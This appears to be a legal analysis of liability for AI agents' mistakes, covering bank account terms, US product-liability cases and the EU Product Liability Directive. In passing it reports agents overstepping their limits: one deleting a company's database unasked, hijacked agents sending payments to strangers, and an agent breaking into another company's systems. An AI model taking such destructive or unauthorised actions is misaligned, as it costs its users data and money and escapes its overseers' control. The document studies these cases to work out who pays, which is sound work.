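The EU rule works well against hijacking because the customer sees the recipient and the amount before any money leaves. It helps less when the agent has misunderstood. A customer who approves the wrong payee on their phone has probably authorised the payment, and Anthropic's experiment with permission requests suggests that many would approve it. People may do better with payments, though, because a €5,000 payment to a named stranger is easier to understand than a line of code.

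### The banks' reasons

Banks have good reason to worry about outside agents, because they did not choose them, cannot test them and have no contract with their suppliers. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper told it to buy, a problem bankers discussed at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a customer says "I told it to spend $50, not $500", the bank has no way to check, so a dishonest customer could buy something, keep it and blame the agent.

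Agents also make fraud harder to spot. Banks look for payments that don't fit a customer's habits, and an agent that logs in at 3 a.m. and pays six bills in a minute may look fraudulent even when it is doing what the customer asked. Bank of America also worries that consumers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved, and Albu reports that the bank is working with agent suppliers on this.

On these facts, it would be unfair to make a bank pay for every bad decision by software it has tried to keep out, especially if the customer read the warning and shared the password anyway.

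### Competition and limited logins

Keeping agents out also protects the banks' income. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Suppose a customer keeps $20,000 in an account that pays nothing while a savings account elsewhere pays 4%. An agent that moved the money would earn the customer $800 a year, and the bank would lose $20,000 in deposits on which it pays no interest.

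Limiting agents may also protect the public. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a factsheet from the financial technology research group FinRegLab, warns that many agents reacting to the same signal could cause liquidity runs, in which customers withdraw money faster than banks can raise it. But a complete block on agents prevents customers from using them to move money to a better savings account, as well as preventing theft. Requiring a person to approve each payment, as Bank of America suggests, would stop most thefts and still let customers move their money elsewhere. A bank that refuses even payments its customer has personally approved needs a reason other than preventing fraud.

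The banks could also offer agents a safer way to access accounts, as Wells Fargo already does for people. Under its May 2026 agreement, a customer can appoint a "delegate", such as a relative or a bookkeeper, who gets their own username and password. The customer can let some users only view the account and others make specified transactions, and can end a delegate's access by telling the bank. An agent that uses the customer's own password can do whatever the customer can do, and the surest way to end its access is to change the password.

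The delegate system would not by itself shift losses away from the customer. Wells Fargo treats everything a delegate does as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law forbids it. But customers could decide in advance how much to risk. If the bank limited an agent to saved payees and $200 a month, a hijacker could not send $5,000 to a stranger. Making the customer answer for the agent would then be much fairer.

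Banks can reasonably say that such a system takes time to build and that agents are new. But the read-only access they already give open banking providers shows that a company can have limited access to an account without the customer's full powers. EU law also lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If one of those payments is unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. This answers much of the objection that a bank has no control over outsiders.

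### Regulators' response

The new terms attracted official attention within weeks. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were said to be examining how banks assign liability for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. These are early inquiries, and neither report describes a finding against a bank.

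California had already said it would investigate whether businesses were using AI to undermine longstanding consumer protections. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) reports that Rohit Chopra announced the investigation in August. Chopra, who used to run the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), heads a state agency that launched in July and houses California's financial regulator among dozens of other bodies. The new agency may or may not be the one now examining the banks.

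A regulator could object to a clause like Citi's even if no court would enforce it against a consumer. A customer who reads in the terms that they authorised a thief's transfer may never file a claim, and the bank then keeps $4,950 it might owe them. But Citibank and Wells Fargo are national banks, which answer mainly to federal regulators, so states may have limited power over their terms.

Federal regulators have been less active. Federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general asked Congress to move the opposite way, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In June, Representative Bill Foster also expressed concern about whether there was enough "legal certainty" for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around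 liability and consumer protection* (2026). The CFPB, which is responsible for the commentary on Regulation E, could provide much of that certainty by stating whether the comment about family members and co-workers also covers software.

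## US liability law: chatbots, vendors and disclaimers

Regulation E gives bank customers some protection, but no comparable federal law limits what Americans can lose when an agent deletes their files or orders the wrong medicine. For those losses they depend mainly on state law, which treats some kinds of loss very differently from others. Courts usually won't enforce a supplier's disclaimer when a defective product injures a consumer, but they will usually enforce the contract when an agent loses a company's data or money.

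### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. The best-known US ruling on whether it covers AI involves Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters.

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using the app in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and his mental health soon declined. According to the case summary by Quimbee, a legal education company, his therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked a chatbot playing Daenerys, a character from *Game of Thrones*, whether it wanted him to come home. The chatbot said yes, and he killed himself moments later.

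His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her complaint included two standard product liability claims.

The first was **design defect**. In many states the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which roughly means showing that the manufacturer left out a precaution worth its cost. Florida's Supreme Court prefers to ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Garcia complained that the app did not verify users' ages or let them screen out indecent content, controls that only the company could have built.

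The second was **failure to warn**, which covers foreseeable risks that reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced. Garcia argued that the company should have warned users or their parents, according to Darrow, which finds cases for plaintiffs' lawyers. But under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger should do so even if it has warned people. A supplier that tells everyone its agents make mistakes could therefore still be liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard.

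In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) granted only part of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Futurism reported, but let Garcia pursue the product liability claims against all of them.

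The part of the ruling on Google may matter most to companies that supply models for other companies' agents. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* identifies it as one of three main issues in the case. Garcia argued that Google was a component maker because it had made the app's language model. Under the Restatement, a component maker is liable only if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A company that only rents out access to a model could use this rule in its defence, but that would be harder for a company that helps a customer design an agent.

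### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to products, not services. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

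Courts have long worried that product liability could make publishers liable for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it treated aeronautical charts differently, because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

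Conway made a similar distinction. She held that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from those defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She was also not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

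This line should be easier to draw for agents than for chatbots. Setzer's case was difficult because the harm came through words. An agent that sends a delete command or pays a stranger expresses no idea to anyone, so its supplier will struggle to argue that the action should be treated like the contents of a book about mushrooms.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places *Garcia* in a trend, which began with lawsuits over social media addiction, of judges looking at how software works and how it was designed instead of whether it is tangible. The law professor Eric Goldman is more sceptical, and warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers may end up destroying the AI industry.

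In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. The case therefore ended before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have applied that reasoning to an AI agent.

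The case also showed how hard it can be to get evidence from a supplier. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the app's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" and that the company was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets.

### When a disclaimer fails

At the same hearing, another mother said Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into private arbitration. The company relied on terms that capped its liability at $100 and that her son had supposedly accepted at 15.

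Under Section 18 of the Restatement, disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies, such as that cap, do not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for "harm to persons" against the seller of a new product. The reasoning is that ordinary buyers know too little about a product's dangers and have too little bargaining power to make a fair deal over their own safety. The Restatement leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could agree to such a limit, but people who click "accept" on a standard form are not in that position.

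Under Section 18, a plaintiff still has to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An arbitration clause may still be enforceable, because it changes who decides the claim, not how much the claim is worth. The section does not cover property damage or financial loss.

The main source of law for those losses is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods. A business that sells goods normally promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, even if the contract doesn't say so. Section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim this promise. The disclaimer must either mention "merchantability" or use an expression such as "as is". If it is in writing, it must also be conspicuous, which is why many terms of service put it in capital letters.

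A vendor cannot easily disclaim a specific promise. If the contract states that an agent always asks before deleting files, a general disclaimer elsewhere will not cancel that promise. Vendors therefore promise very little in their contracts. They may promise more in their advertising, but many contracts exclude anything the customer was told beforehand.

Section 2-719 covers liability caps and similar limits. The parties may agree that the buyer's only remedy is a repair or a refund. If that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for example because the seller promises repairs but never manages to fix the product, the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies. The refund in SpaceXSI's enterprise terms guards against such a failure.

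The parties may also exclude consequential damages, meaning further losses such as a week's missed sales, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts presume that it is unconscionable for injuries caused by consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. Courts often apply Article 2 to packaged software, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that runs on the supplier's servers. If it does not, courts will apply ordinary contract law, which also enforces most clear disclaimers between businesses.

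Unconscionability is a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce contracts that are too unfair. Courts usually look for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms that the customer could not negotiate, and an unfair result. A consumer who accepts an AI agent's terms of service can often show an unfair process, but an unfair result is harder to show because courts judge the contract as it stood when the parties made it. A judge may therefore think a $120 liability cap is reasonable for a $20 subscription, even if it looks outrageous after a $50,000 loss.

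Businesses rarely win this argument. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), the construction company Mortenson used a program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. The supplier already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers. The licence limited the supplier's liability to the fee for the software, and Washington's Supreme Court enforced the limit even though Mortenson had never negotiated it, a precedent that strongly favours suppliers of AI agents.

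California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. This will rarely help a customer whose agent went wrong, because the supplier did not intend the harm, even if the agent's explanation makes it sound deliberate.

### Lost data and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule usually prevents a customer from avoiding the contract by suing in tort. Under the rule, a person who suffers a purely financial loss from a product generally has to rely on contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines damaged only themselves, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the companies operating the ships sue the manufacturer in tort. It reasoned that commercial parties can decide between themselves who bears such a risk and adjust the price.

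Suppose an agent that orders repeat prescriptions requests the wrong dose, and the customer takes the tablets and gets a $50,000 hospital bill. Suppose the same agent also deletes a small firm's customer records, which cost $50,000 to rebuild. Both customers pay $20 a month under contracts that cap liability at $100 or six months' fees.

| | Injured consumer | Business with deleted records |
|---|---|---|
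| Main claim | Product liability in tort | Breach of contract |
| What the customer must prove | That the agent is a product with a defect that caused the injury | That the supplier broke a promise in the contract |
| Effect of the disclaimer | Normally none | May defeat the whole claim |
| Effect of the cap | Normally none | Limits recovery to $120 |
| Most the customer can recover | $50,000 | $120 |

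If a jury decided that the consumer was 20% at fault for not reading the label, the award would fall to $40,000, which is still more than 300 times what the business could get. Control does not explain the difference, because neither customer could see inside the model and the supplier might have prevented both accidents with a similar check.

The business could reply that the agent damaged something other than itself. The economic loss rule normally has an exception for damage to "other property", and a customer database is not part of the agent. The exception would probably apply if a robot had burned the firm's paper files, but digital records are less certain because some courts do not treat data as tangible property. A federal appeals court took that view in 2003, in an insurance dispute over faulty AOL software. Some judges also refuse to apply the exception where the damage is what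 the parties would have expected if the product failed, and lost data is an obvious risk of a tool that edits databases.

PocketOS would face these obstacles if it sued in tort over its deleted database. Its better argument might be that a supplier lied about its safeguards, because many states allow claims for deliberate misrepresentation despite the economic loss rule. PocketOS would then have to show that someone knowingly made a false statement, not just that an agent failed.

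The rule sensibly limits a supplier's liability, because losses from one software fault can spread from its customers to their customers and so on. But in *East River* the Supreme Court assumed that buyers can negotiate. A small firm that accepts standard terms online cannot, yet the law treats it much like the shipping companies in that case.

The rule can also leave outsiders with no claim against a software supplier. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well in the wrong place because its geological contractor had used faulty software. The oil company had no contract with the software's maker, and a Texas appeals court held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim. The timber merchant whose $4,800 went to a stranger is better off, because the workshop still owes it for the timber. The workshop then pays twice unless it can recover the first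 payment.

### The company that puts a chatbot on its website

Outsiders often have an easier claim against the company that uses an AI system than against the one that built it. In a Canadian example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after the flight. This contradicted another page on the same website, and Air Canada refused to pay.

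Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Although the loss was purely financial, Moffatt could recover it in tort because he had reasonably relied on careless information from a company that owed him a duty of care.

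The tribunal did not ask who had built the chatbot or whether Air Canada could have corrected the answer in advance, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the system worked. The airline mentioned its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part, so the decision does not settle whether a disclaimer would have protected it. Small claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts. The result still seems fair. Moffatt could not have known that one page was more reliable than the other, while the airline had chosen the chatbot and could have made it link to the fare rules instead of answering. If a vendor was at fault, Air Canada could seek compensation under its contract with that vendor.

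### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a vendor may also be liable to people who aren't its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

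Workday replied that it was not the employer and did not make hiring decisions. But US discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act on another's behalf. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own rules, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to seek out other applicants aged 40 or over for a joint age discrimination claim. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

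Whether a vendor can defend itself by saying it had no control depends on what its software did for the employer. If the software only applied the employer's criteria, the vendor has a good defence. If it recommended some candidates and screened out others by its own methods, the vendor exercised some of the employer's control and can share the liability. The employer remains liable too, so an applicant may be able to sue both.

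*Mobley* depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. Many AI agents do more on their own than Workday's software did, but most people harmed by an agent have no similar statute to rely on. A customer whose own agent deletes a database is also not an outsider, unlike the job applicant in *Mobley*.

### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". People often attribute this argument to Air Canada.

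Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. These are mostly arguments about who had control. A bookkeeper cannot use "the agent did it" as a defence, but can argue that the supplier gave no way to see the account number before the payment went out. A supplier can argue that the workshop switched off the approval step.

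Such an argument may reduce a defendant's share of the fault without reducing what an outsider can collect from it. In California, each defendant at fault can be liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. Suppose a jury finds a user 10% at fault and a supplier 90% at fault for $50,000 in medical bills. If the supplier is bankrupt, the victim can collect the full $50,000 from the user. If the supplier is solvent and pays the victim, it may try to recover the money from the user under an indemnity clause.

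Assembly Bill 316 stops suppliers from blaming the software, but not from relying on an indemnity or an attribution clause.

### The FTC chairman on agents as tools

Federal officials have begun to take a similar view of the "autonomy" defence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event in Austin that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?"

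*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had followed instructions. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also suggested developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Five days after the speech, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation.

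The tool argument works well against a developer that ran the test itself, but it is less useful to customers. When a workshop tells an agent to pay its bills, the workshop is instructing the tool, so a supplier could quote Ferguson to defend its attribution clause. The argument also doesn't fit PocketOS, where nobody told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa points out that the agent never exceeded its access, and argues that investigators should look at access as well as instructions.

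Ferguson's earlier record also suggests he would not blame suppliers for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, partly because its original complaint had not alleged such knowledge, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. On the same day as his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. An agent supplier that advertises safeguards it doesn't have probably faces a greater risk of FTC action than one whose agent simply makes a mistake.

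Section 5 does contain a test that depends on control, because a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. A supplier could argue that customers can avoid losing files by keeping backups. That argument would be much weaker if the supplier had switched customers to a new model overnight without telling them. But customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case.

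Brinsa notes that FTC chairman Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, and Ferguson himself says existing law should be tried before Congress writes more. Existing law also has gaps outside consumer protection. According to Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute punishes people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission, but a company whose agent breaks in without being told to may not have intended that.

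### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the U.S. Senate would remove most of the obstacles that customers now face. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems and define those systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether software counts. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system.

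The bill defines harm to include physical injury, financial injury and damage to property other than the AI system itself. A court could therefore not use the economic loss rule to dismiss a claim over stolen money or deleted records. The claimant would still have to prove a breach of warranty, a defect or a failure to take reasonable care. A supplier would not have to warn users about an open and obvious risk.

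Section 201 would bar developers from using contract terms that waive a customer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm under the bill or state law. Courts could not enforce such terms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, this covers consumers' terms and contracts with business deployers. Flat disclaimers and class action waivers would probably fail. Liability caps might survive, because a judge would have to decide which ones are unreasonable. A cap of twelve months' fees might hold against a large company that negotiated its contract, but a $120 cap probably would not hold against a customer that lost its business.

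Under the bill, a deployer who uses an AI system as its developer intended would not normally be liable for its defects, and could have the case against them dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. A deployer would be liable like a developer only after intentionally misusing the system or making a substantial change that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably expected. Changes that only reduce risk would not count, so a workshop could add a spending limit without taking on the developer's liability.

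There is an exception for developers that are insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer may then have to stand in for the developer and seek reimbursement from it afterward, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A user with no control could therefore still end up paying, since a bankrupt developer could not reimburse them. But an outsider would at least have someone to sue, and deployers would have a reason to avoid suppliers that might disappear.

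A drafting problem in the bill could prevent a company like PocketOS from suing. The bill's liability sections refer to "harm to business or consumer", and it defines a person to include a corporation. But the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Under a literal reading, if an agent deleted a company's database, the company could not bring the case itself and would have to persuade an attorney general to do so.

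The AI LEAD Act is not close to becoming law. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill in committee since the day it was introduced, and an August 2026 copy of PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still lists it as "Introduced". It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, so Hawley would have to reintroduce it with a different partner.

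## The EU Product Liability Directive and the limits of disclaimers

The AI LEAD Act is only a bill, but the European Union has already adopted a law with many of the same features. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and a contract cannot take that protection away. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

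The new rules cover products placed on the market from that day, after the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed a one-day gap between the old directive and the new one. Agents released earlier stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case they count as new products. A software update can be such a modification, so a supplier that turns a 2025 writing assistant into an agent that runs commands might bring it under the new rules.

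### Software and the manufacturer's control

Character Technologies argued in Florida that its app was not a product. That argument would fail under the directive, which lists software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. Information is not a product under the directive, so an error in an electronic encyclopedia falls outside the rules, similar to the contents of the mushroom book in *Winter*.

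Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a component or a change to the product, or if it can supply updates. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers therefore has control for as long as it offers the service.

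If an overnight update makes an agent delete shared folders, the supplier cannot defend itself by proving that the version the customer signed up for was safe. The same applies if the product lacked an update it needed to stay safe. Courts also judge a product by the safety people could expect when it left the manufacturer's control. A hosted agent stays under that control, so it has to meet current standards rather than those in place at its launch. The suppliers that Pandit and colleagues studied reserve the right to change their services without notice. They can keep that right in Europe, but they are liable for the harm a bad change causes.

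A supplier's control over its product has limits, so it is not responsible for a missing fix if the customer refused to install it. Making a connection to another company's tool possible does not by itself mean the supplier consents to that connection. If a user connects a faulty calendar tool to an agent, the agent's supplier generally isn't liable for the calendar's defects unless it presented the calendar as part of its own product.

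### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. The test does not cover usefulness, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes dull emails. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity, the effects of connected products and any ability to learn after release.

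Suppliers of agents rely heavily on warnings, which protect them less under the directive than under their contracts. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a supplier cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Anthropic's statement that actions may not work as the user intended would therefore give it little protection.

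Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. In an Anthropic experiment, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a supplier would struggle to argue that a careless click on "approve" was unforeseeable.

Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable if that behaviour causes harm. This addresses Matthias's worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, at least as to who pays.

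Suppliers still have defences. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so Railway's decision to delay all deletions by 48 hours would not by itself prove that its earlier system was defective. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. Member states may withdraw this defence for some products. An agent supplier would find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular deletion if it had already published reports of the same kind of failure, as Anthropic had for Opus 4.6.

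Nobody yet knows how safe an agent has to be, so one that ruins a folder once in 10,000 tasks may or may not be defective. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts will have to decide which software faults justify compensation.

### Evidence and proof

A customer who suspects a defect usually has no logs to prove it. Under the directive, a claimant who shows their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to compile new documents from its data and present them in a form people can understand. Garcia complained that Character Technologies was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. In Europe, a judge can limit who sees such material instead of letting the company withhold it.

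These disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the lawsuit. If the useful log belongs to another company in the chain, national law decides whether the claimant can get it. The claimant must still prove a defect, a loss and a link between them, but courts have to presume some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
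| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

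The last row probably matters most for AI, because under it a claimant does not have to explain how the model works. The second row also covers products that lack a legally required log. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the user's own script deleted the files.

### The user's fault and the supplier's disclaimer

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A user who gave an agent the only copy of some files, against clear advice, might lose part of the claim. The court considers what that user could control and actually did, whereas an attribution clause makes every user responsible in advance.

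A third party's fault does not reduce the supplier's liability. If a criminal exploits a security defect to hijack an agent and wipe a family's computer, the supplier must compensate the family for the whole loss.

Article 15 prevents suppliers from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract, so a warranty disclaimer, liability cap or attribution clause has no effect on that person's claims under the directive. The US Restatement gives similar protection only for injuries to people, while the directive also covers damage to property and private data.

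The wording of Article 15 leaves open whether it covers indemnities. Suppose an agent that controls a heating system injures a guest, and the supplier compensates the guest in full. The guest has then received the compensation that Article 15 protects. If the supplier seeks reimbursement from the homeowner under an indemnity, the homeowner probably has to rely on consumer contract law to contest it.

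### Who and what the directive leaves out

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their own losses. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. However, an insurer that has compensated a victim may be able to take over that person's claim.

The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. If an agent sends a consumer's €4,800 to a stranger, the consumer has to rely on payment law or the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new duties of companies that sell agents with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October. The bank told customers who gave their login details to an agent that they would bear the resulting losses. The directive would not cover those losses.

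The rule for data is stricter than the one for property. The directive covers a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family life, but not a file used for both. The European Union says it excluded such files to avoid too many lawsuits. A self-employed translator is a natural person but still can't claim for lost client files. Coding and office agents mostly handle professional data, so the directive excludes much of the damage they are likely to cause.

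### Family photographs and customer records

Suppose a supplier updates its agent and the new version wrongly identifies original files as duplicates. A family and a small company each ask it to remove duplicate files. It destroys the family's photographs, which a recovery service restores for €1,200, and the company's customer records, which cost €50,000 to rebuild. Both customers pay €20 a month under terms that cap the supplier's liability at €120.

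| | Family | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restoring the data | €1,200 | €50,000 |
| Claim under the directive | Yes | No |
| Effect of the cap | None | Applies unless contract law makes it invalid |
| Likely recovery | €1,200 | At most €120 if the cap is valid |

The family has a strong case. The supplier controlled the update, and an agent that deletes originals when asked to remove duplicates has obviously malfunctioned. Even if a court found the family 25% at fault, the family would still get €900. It also benefits from the end of a rule that made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which makes smaller claims more worthwhile.

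The company cannot claim compensation under the directive, although the agent, the update and the mistake were identical. It is not a natural person and its records are professional data, and either fact alone rules out its claim.

The family would also get nothing if it had a free backup, because it would have no material loss. It might get very little if nobody could restore the photographs, even though it could recover €1,200 if they were restored. This is because the directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law, and German law does not generally compensate for sentimental value.

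Businesses can usually insure and back up their data more easily than families can. This is some reason to treat the two differently, though a weaker one for a three-person firm.

### Products built on open-source frameworks

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent framework are not liable under it, even if a defect in their code injures someone.

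A company that builds a commercial agent on that framework is liable for defects in the framework as well as in its own work. It usually can't make the volunteers reimburse it, because they are exempt and their licence disclaims liability. This seems reasonable, because the company chose the code, could have tested or changed it, and earns money from the finished product.

If the framework came from a commercial supplier, the injured person could claim the full loss from either that supplier or the company that built the agent, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. The supplier of a rented model may be liable in the same way as the maker of a defective component. Its defence would be that the fault lay in the design of the finished agent or in the instructions the agent's builder gave the model supplier.

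A free framework is not automatically exempt. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Google gives away Gemini CLI but also sells access to the models behind it, so a court might well decide that the exemption doesn't apply.

The directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes a business that develops a product for its own use. If the furniture workshop assembles its own agent and the agent destroys a customer's private data, the workshop may have to compensate the customer even if it took every reasonable precaution.

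### The fairness test for consumer contracts

Contract law still decides most claims over lost money. Consumers' main protection is the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stays in force.

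The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply the test in *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. A court checks for an imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with what national law would provide without it. It assesses good faith by asking whether a fair supplier could reasonably expect the consumer to have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

SpaceXSI's attribution clause makes European consumers responsible for everything Grok does autonomously on their behalf. Suppose a user asks Grok to tidy one folder and a faulty update makes it delete another. National law would normally make a supplier at fault pay for its bad performance. Read literally, the clause moves that cost to the user, who could neither test nor delay the update. A court can review the clause because it was not negotiated and does not set the price or describe the main service.

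A consumer might well agree in negotiations to answer for actions they ordered, such as a rude email that Grok sent at their request. A well-advised consumer would be much less likely to agree to pay for deletions that nobody requested and only the supplier could have prevented, so on this reading the clause is probably unfair.

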